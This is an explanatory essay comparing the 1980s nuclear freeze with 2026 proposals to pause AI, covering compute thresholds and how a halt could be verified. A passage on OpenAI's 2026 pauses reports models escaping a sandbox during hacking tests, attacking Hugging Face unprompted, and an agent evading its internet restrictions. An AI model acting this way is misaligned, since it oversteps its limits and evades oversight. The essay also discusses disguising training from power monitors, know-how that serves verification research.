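The November 1982 elections fell between the two House debates, and freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats. Reagan told reporters that month that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, citing FBI and CIA officials, said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

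In 1983 opponents no longer had the votes to defeat a freeze in the House, so they delayed the resolution and added amendments. One required the freeze to end if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. The resolution had no legal force, and some members who voted for it also voted for the MX, a new long-range missile that a real freeze would have stopped. Voters could not tell from the freeze vote alone whether their representative supported a halt to new weapons.

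Senators had another alternative, the "build-down", which would retire two old warheads for every new one. After setting the freeze aside, they voted 84 to 13 to keep the build-down under consideration, on the condition that its sponsors then withdraw it.

In December 1983 the campaign made a stricter demand. It asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviet Union halted the same activities. This would have had real effects, and the freeze lost some of its support in Congress because members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile. The looser resolution had attracted a larger coalition partly because it let members support both.

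The Soviet Union had proposed a similar comprehensive freeze at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it that December, with the United States voting against it. In 1984 the Democratic Party put a freeze in its platform, but its presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, lost to Reagan in a landslide. Press coverage had already fallen sharply, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, which had campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s.

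The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that protest declines when governments appear able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. Reagan's Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, which opened in June 1982, may have had that effect. They gave worried voters some reason to think the government was dealing with the arms race, although it was still building weapons.

### Did it change Reagan's policy?

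The two governments never negotiated a bilateral freeze, so the demand as worded failed in the 1980s. Because it was specific, its supporters could not easily deny the failure. Wittner nevertheless argues that by the early 1990s the campaign "had succeeded in securing its objectives". By then, he writes, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals.

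Much of his evidence comes from Reagan's own officials. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, describes a "huge effort" against the freeze. He chaired an interagency group and told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within 30 days. Memos from the period support McFarlane's account. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a book by the historian Henry Maar, quotes declassified White House papers in which officials worried about an "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment".

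These records show that the White House feared the movement, but it could have responded with better publicity and left its policy unchanged. Wittner's evidence about money is more persuasive. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles, and Congress funded only 50. McFarlane said that the administration needed political support to get money for weapons, and that this support required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Public opposition to the arms race could therefore affect negotiations even though the freeze resolution had no legal force.

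The connection with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is less direct. The treaty removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe, whereas a freeze would have left the Soviet ones in place. In November 1981, four months before the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan had proposed removing them all. This "zero option" responded mainly to protests in Western Europe, where the United States planned to install new missiles. On the night of the announcement, an American official told Mary Kaldor, a European campaigner, "we got the idea from your banners". The banners read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20".

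Some officials later said they had designed the offer so that the Soviet Union would reject it. It became a treaty after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and agreed, in February 1987, to negotiate on these missiles separately from American missile defences. According to notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting, he described the move as a response to world public opinion. That supports Wittner's broader claim about anti-nuclear protest, though it doesn't show how much influence the American freeze had compared with the European campaigns.

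Others give the credit to Reagan. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that "peace through strength" had worked. Several former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. *Peace through strength* (Peterson, 2011) traces Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons to 1945, when he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them. That dislike helps to explain why he welcomed Gorbachev's proposals though many of his advisers objected, but not why he had so little interest in negotiating at the start of his first term.

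Meyer makes a more limited claim than Wittner. He thinks the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control in the early 1980s, which later gave Gorbachev room for reform. But he warns that officials rarely credit protesters, so historians must infer influence from policy changes that are hard to explain without it. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026), on his blog Politics Outdoors, he calls the outcome "both less and more" than most activists had imagined and leaves readers to decide whether it was a victory.

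The timing fits Meyer's account best. Two days after senators introduced the freeze resolution in March 1982, the administration announced that it would soon propose strategic arms reductions. Talks with the Soviet Union began that June, but the two governments did not sign a treaty to cut nuclear weapons until more than five years later, when Reagan was negotiating with Gorbachev.

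## What exactly would an AI pause or freeze stop?

On 20 October 2026, activists across 50 American cities and college campuses joined a walkout to demand "Freeze AI Now". The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the walkout and took the nuclear freeze as its model. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable recalls the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982, after which, it claims, Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". Forsberg's freeze proposal listed the activities that would stop, but campaigners against AI have been less definite about what they want to stop.

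Irreplaceable's freeze is one of several such demands. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was the first to attract wide attention. PauseAI, a campaign group founded the same year, wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the most advanced general-purpose AI. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. Another group, Stop the AI Race, was a partner in the October walkout, and one of its organisers spoke at the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

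| Demand | What stops | Who must stop | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "All AI labs", with governments to step in if they refuse | The labs' agreement, "immediately" | Six months at the earliest |
| PauseAI | Development of the most advanced general-purpose AI | Developers in states that join a treaty | The treaty | Knowing how to build such AI safely and keep it under democratic control |
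| Freeze AI Now | AI development | Developers in the United States | "Now" | A plan for safety, oversight and shared benefits |
| Stop AI | Development of smarter-than-human AI | Developers everywhere | Government bans | Nothing |

### Which work would stop

An AI company could halt pre-training, post-training, testing, its own staff's use of a new model, or the model's release to customers. The 2023 letter covered only training. The Future of Life Institute explained a week later that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. OpenAI could therefore have obeyed the letter while selling GPT-4 and finding better ways to use it.

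The institute also responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". It did not name a threshold. A specific number would have made the demand much easier to check, though it would have had all the weaknesses of compute as a proxy. OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by September 2026, so a pause on those terms would now stop far more than the few giant experiments the signatories had in mind.

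News reports differ on what Freeze AI Now wants to freeze. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reports that the protesters want "a national freeze on AI development". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) refers to a freeze on "rapid" development in the summary under its headline, but to a pause on development in general in the article itself. Halting all AI development would stop work on small research models and medical software as well as the next GPT, while halting only rapid development would require someone to decide what counts as rapid.

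Like Forsberg's freeze, an AI freeze would need a rule about maintenance. Companies fix security holes in models already in use, and safety researchers often have to train a model to test a safeguard. If a freeze allowed such work, inspectors would have to distinguish it from work that makes a model more capable, even though a single training run can do both.

### Who would have to stop

Unlike Forsberg's freeze, a national AI freeze would not bind the foreign rival, but Congress could impose it without waiting for China. PauseAI's treaty would cover foreign competitors, but it could not take effect until governments had negotiated it.

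How far a national halt would set a country back depends partly on its length. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. By Finke's estimate, that might still be barely true, but an open-ended American freeze could erase the lead. Supporters of a freeze may think the lead is worth giving up if the alternative is a race towards systems nobody can control, but they would still have to persuade voters who want both safety and an American advantage.

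### How a pause would end

The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and they also wanted new regulators, auditing and liability rules. The institute conceded that these reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The six months would therefore probably have ended well before the work was finished, leaving the labs and the campaigners to argue about whether to extend the pause.

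The institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The halt ended with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists prohibited certain experiments and wrote safety rules for others. Unlike today's AI companies, those scientists were not competing for a market.

Finke looks at the same problem for an agreement between governments. His example is a cap on training compute, signed by the NATO countries and China, that they would raise in steps as the danger receded. He examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

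He proposes four tests for an exit condition. It should track the real level of risk, everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, it should leave governments enough freedom to act, and it should preferably have worked before. The first two tend to conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but AI may be no safer by then. Developers who expect a pause to expire can also use it to prepare a burst of new work, much as Soviet scientists prepared for new nuclear tests during the 1958–1961 moratorium.

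A council of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments might hesitate to let it decide because they could disagree with it about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. They could instead give the council a published list of technical problems, such as proving mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements, and relax the cap once researchers had solved them. That would be easier to check, if experts could agree on which problems to list. Whatever the condition, companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy its wording whether or not doing so made AI safer, and people who wanted the limit to stay for other reasons could try to stop anyone from meeting the condition.

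Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. He suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. Governments could start the pause without first agreeing on how to end it, but it may be hard to persuade a legislature to accept limits before it knows the conditions for lifting them.

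Freeze AI Now has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Anyone can see whether Congress has adopted a plan for safety, oversight and shared benefits, but people can disagree about whether the plan is good enough. Congress could end the freeze with a weak law if any plan counts, so if the campaign wants to require a good plan, it needs to say who judges it.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI announced two pauses of its own in 2026. In July, some of its models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber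 capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written safety policy, requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reaches the "critical" level. The company had therefore defined in advance what would trigger extra precautions, which the campaigners' demands do not do. However, OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

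OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and safety tests continued, and OpenAI did not mention any halt to pre-training. The two-week pause seems to have ended by the time the public heard about it. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before starting the largest run, but it did not say how much would be enough.

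The second pause was broader. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that on 20 September an AI agent got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in how OpenAI filtered requests to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company halted training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any use of them with outside tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers kept running.

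OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company announced it only on 25 September, so the public did not know about it for nearly half of those 11 days. OpenAI said at the time that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and the pause ended when the company was satisfied.

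OpenAI made changes that an inspector could test. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. By November, it said, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI announced its first group of embedded outside assessors, which included METR, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but they arrived too late to watch either pause. The public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what had stopped and when.

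OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the company's second pause, may offer a better restart condition. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. Outsiders could check whether the required document existed if the developer had to publish it or show it to a regulator, but they would find it harder to judge whether its argument was sound.

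On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A delayed release is the easiest kind of halt for outsiders to see, because the product is not on sale. But it does not reduce the risk from a model the company is still running internally, and the summer's escapes happened during internal use.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". The pauses are weaker evidence that companies would accept what campaigners want. Each lasted two weeks or less and applied to one company, which kept its products on sale. OpenAI's second pause had ended 19 days before the protesters gathered outside its office to demand a freeze.

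### What the calls to slow down commit anyone to

By then the heads of the largest AI companies were also talking about slowing down. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories left open when anyone should use those tools.

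Competition was the usual reason for not stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might each prefer that all of them slow down, but none of which can risk going first. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to his staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

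Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in public, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

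Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not say how much his company would slow down, or by when, so the evaluators would have no speed limit to enforce. There is still a case for starting with evaluators, because a promise to slow down would be worth more if someone could already check it. The nuclear powers used the opposite order in 1958, when they stopped testing before they had agreed on any inspections.

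Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less persuasive for the regulators and auditors that the 2023 letter also asked for, since governments could have started setting those up without waiting for better models.

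Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be the only kind of slowdown companies would accept voluntarily, but it would also suit whichever company was in the lead.

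In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. He proposed legislation instead, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has promised that concrete proposals for pacing will come "soon".

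On its campaign page, Irreplaceable nevertheless quotes Amodei's sentence about slowing the pace, above a button for signing the demand for a freeze.

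## Can a limit on training compute work like a limit on warheads?

The Future of Life Institute never put a number on the compute threshold it suggested for its pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They cite as a precedent the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each, and argue that a numerical cap prevents disputes about what words mean. But the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which they also cite, led to years of disputes about measurement.

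### Counting a training run

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training it must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

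Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the same year, is sparse, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

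6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

Outsiders can do these calculations because Meta and DeepSeek published the inputs. When a developer keeps them secret, an auditor can instead estimate training compute from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieved.

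The formula covers only the main training run, so a legal definition has to specify what else counts. The MIRI draft includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, it would also require developers to report either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever was higher.

### The lines in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up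 to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

The American threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more compute than that and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California and New York laws still include compute thresholds, and a bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would set one at 10^25.

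Llama 3.1's training compute is above the EU threshold but below the old American one, while DeepSeek-V3's is below both. A developer could legally cross either threshold by accepting extra duties, so neither was a limit like START's ceilings.

### Treaty proposals a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set outright limits on training compute, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a limit.

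| Rule | Extra duties, monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Llama 3.1 (3.8 × 10^25) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Extra duties | Below the line |
| 2023 US order (rescinded) | 10^26 | None | Below the line | Below the line |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| Global "pause button" | None listed | 10^25 | Banned | Below the line |
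| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence | Below both lines |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence | Below both lines |

The "pause button" entry is less certain than it looks, because Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as an outright limit, but the main text of the proposal gives it as an example of a ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny".

The last two proposals set the same limit on total training compute, 10^27 operations, but different limits on how fast a group of connected chips may calculate. A developer would need more than three years to reach that total at the 10^19 operations a second that *A Narrow Path* allows, and about four months at Aguirre's limit of 10^20.

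American officials' proposals for the 1974 nuclear test limit differed by only a factor of two. The AI proposals differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and chose a low limit because one set too high could be catastrophic. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model they put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts today's leading models near 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If that is right, the looser treaties would freeze training at roughly its present scale, while the MIRI draft would limit runs to a thousandth of that.

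### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today and a treaty bans training above 10^25, leaving a tenfold margin. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the same ability needs less compute each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. About a month later, a developer could produce the dangerous ability without breaking the treaty.

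A margin lasts log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall) years. The table also gives figures for a thousandfold margin, the gap between the strictest and loosest treaty proposals.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

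A threefold fall is a common estimate but now looks rather low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three figures between just under three and about four. Their agreement is weaker than it seems, because one comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the operations needed to run a model, not to train it.

The tenfold figure comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It is Anson Ho's guess, which includes post-training and has an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". But some direct comparisons show fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

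The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability, then averages the trends with subjective weights. The weights make the result uncertain, but tracking the least compute is suitable here because a limit fails once any developer can reach the restricted ability with less compute than the limit allows.

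A ceiling might also slow this erosion. Ho describes research suggesting that some innovations help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If developers could not keep enlarging their training runs, they would miss some of these gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a millionth of the strictest proposed limit.

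Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and require larger training runs to use only approved techniques. This could make the ceiling last longer, but inspectors could no longer check compliance just by counting. They would have to judge what scientists were trying to discover, partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

### Getting around the count

Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its official training compute total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked models by total training compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

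*Beyond Training* found that no existing threshold rule attaches any obligation to the compute used when people run a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including this compute in any measure of what a model can do. That would make the measure more complete, but regulators would lose some early warning, because the amount of compute used depends on what customers later ask the model to do.

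Distilling a large model into a small one can save even more compute. Epoch AI's Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's total. But a company that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used, and companies could keep using large models trained before a treaty as teachers. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models.

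A developer might also split a training run into stages that each fall below the limit but together exceed it, which is why the EU counts cumulative compute. Splitting a run between buildings is harder to deal with. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Better methods for training across many small sites would undermine the first condition.

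The MIRI draft would allow no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to work together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so one such cluster is unlikely to break the ban. A hundred such clusters in different places would need about a week if they could be linked efficiently. Governments could respond by lowering the size limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. *The Closing Window* warns that smaller limits would mean more intrusive tracking and that skilled evaders might disguise their traffic.

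### The case for an imperfect number

The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders such as Heim and Koessler accept much of her evidence and want thresholds only as a first filter. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, would rather limit models by their abilities, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

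Regulators can also change the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

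Europe has been slow to revise its threshold, and much of the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it planned to brief governments that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

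Progress in AI supports both raising the threshold and lowering it. Training the largest models now takes far more than 10^25 operations, so the threshold covers models well behind the frontier. But a model trained with 10^25 operations today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether regulators want to cover only the few most advanced developers or every model above a fixed level of danger.

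The same disagreement has come up in Washington. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. An agency would review the criteria at least annually. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If the bill keeps the June proposal's revenue or spending test, it would exempt small startups however much compute they used, though successful ones could be covered as they grew.

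A badly set compute threshold does limited damage if regulators have other ways to reach a dangerous model. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A ban that relied on the threshold alone would miss such a model. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would also make a ban harder to enforce because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, more people would have enough computing power to break it.

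### How well the warhead comparison holds

A limit on training compute resembles a limit on warheads in that negotiators can write it as a number and auditors with access to the records can check it. But inspectors can count warheads again next year, whereas training compute measures a run that has already happened. This makes it more like the yield of a nuclear test, except that a training run produces no shock wave that foreign instruments can record.

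Nuclear limits lost some of their meaning as missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, but a limit of a thousand warheads still allowed only a thousand, and their explosive power did not grow in storage. With AI, the same permitted number of training operations produces a more capable system every year, even if everyone obeys the limit.

START also reduced what each side already had. A limit on new training is closer to the production part of the 1980s freeze, because existing models stay in place and their owners can keep copying them. The nearest AI counterpart to a missile launcher is the chip, which inspectors can count, seal or remove. The MIRI draft relies on counting chips to make its limit on operations enforceable.

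## Could outsiders tell whether an AI halt was being kept?

Nobody yet counts AI chips on the scale the MIRI draft would need. PauseAI concedes in *Building the Pause Button* that "as of now we do not have a Pause Button". Governments that signed a halt would have to find every large group of chips and learn what it was being used for. How hard that is depends heavily on how many chips a violation takes.

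### The size of a forbidden training run

In a real training run, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10^25 operations in that time would need about 3,200 chips:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3,200

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so outsiders can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment.

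| Operations in 90 days | H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | A huge site with its own cooling plant |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | Rows of large cooling towers |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.3 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

A government willing to take a year would need only about 800 chips for 10^25 operations and 80 for 10^24.

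Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, including one of 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program working from public images.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can see a constant 10 MW load, but that load could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The 320 chips in the smallest example would use less power than two of Nvidia's newest racks, which draw 190 to 230 kilowatts each, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Millions of commercial customers use electricity on that scale.

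Outsiders could therefore spot a site capable of training at today's frontier, near 10^27 operations, much more easily than one that could break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. This makes satellites less useful for enforcing stricter limits.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop chip production.

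No treaty body does this today, and it would not account for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small, law-abiding firms, but a million H100s could do about 300 secret runs of 10^25 operations.

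Inspectors with permission to enter could already put cameras in declared data centres to check that chips stay there. With future chips, servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply, so this method needs more secure hardware.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort all such methods by three tasks: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They found that the eight proposals they compared focused most on known chips. But finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the limit falls. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state worked hard to conceal it.

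### What are the known chips doing?

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, in a cycle that repeats roughly once a second, and they draw more power while calculating. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models their software had not seen before.

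Inspectors would find it easier to attach one meter to a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator passed off as inference without disguising the power signal. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated it, and even then a full day of readings exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. The results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would set off false alarms.

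A meter that can detect training may still be poor at measuring how much occurred. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide, because the energy used per operation varies and the operator controls much of that variation. The limit became much tighter when inspectors could also re-run the declared work.

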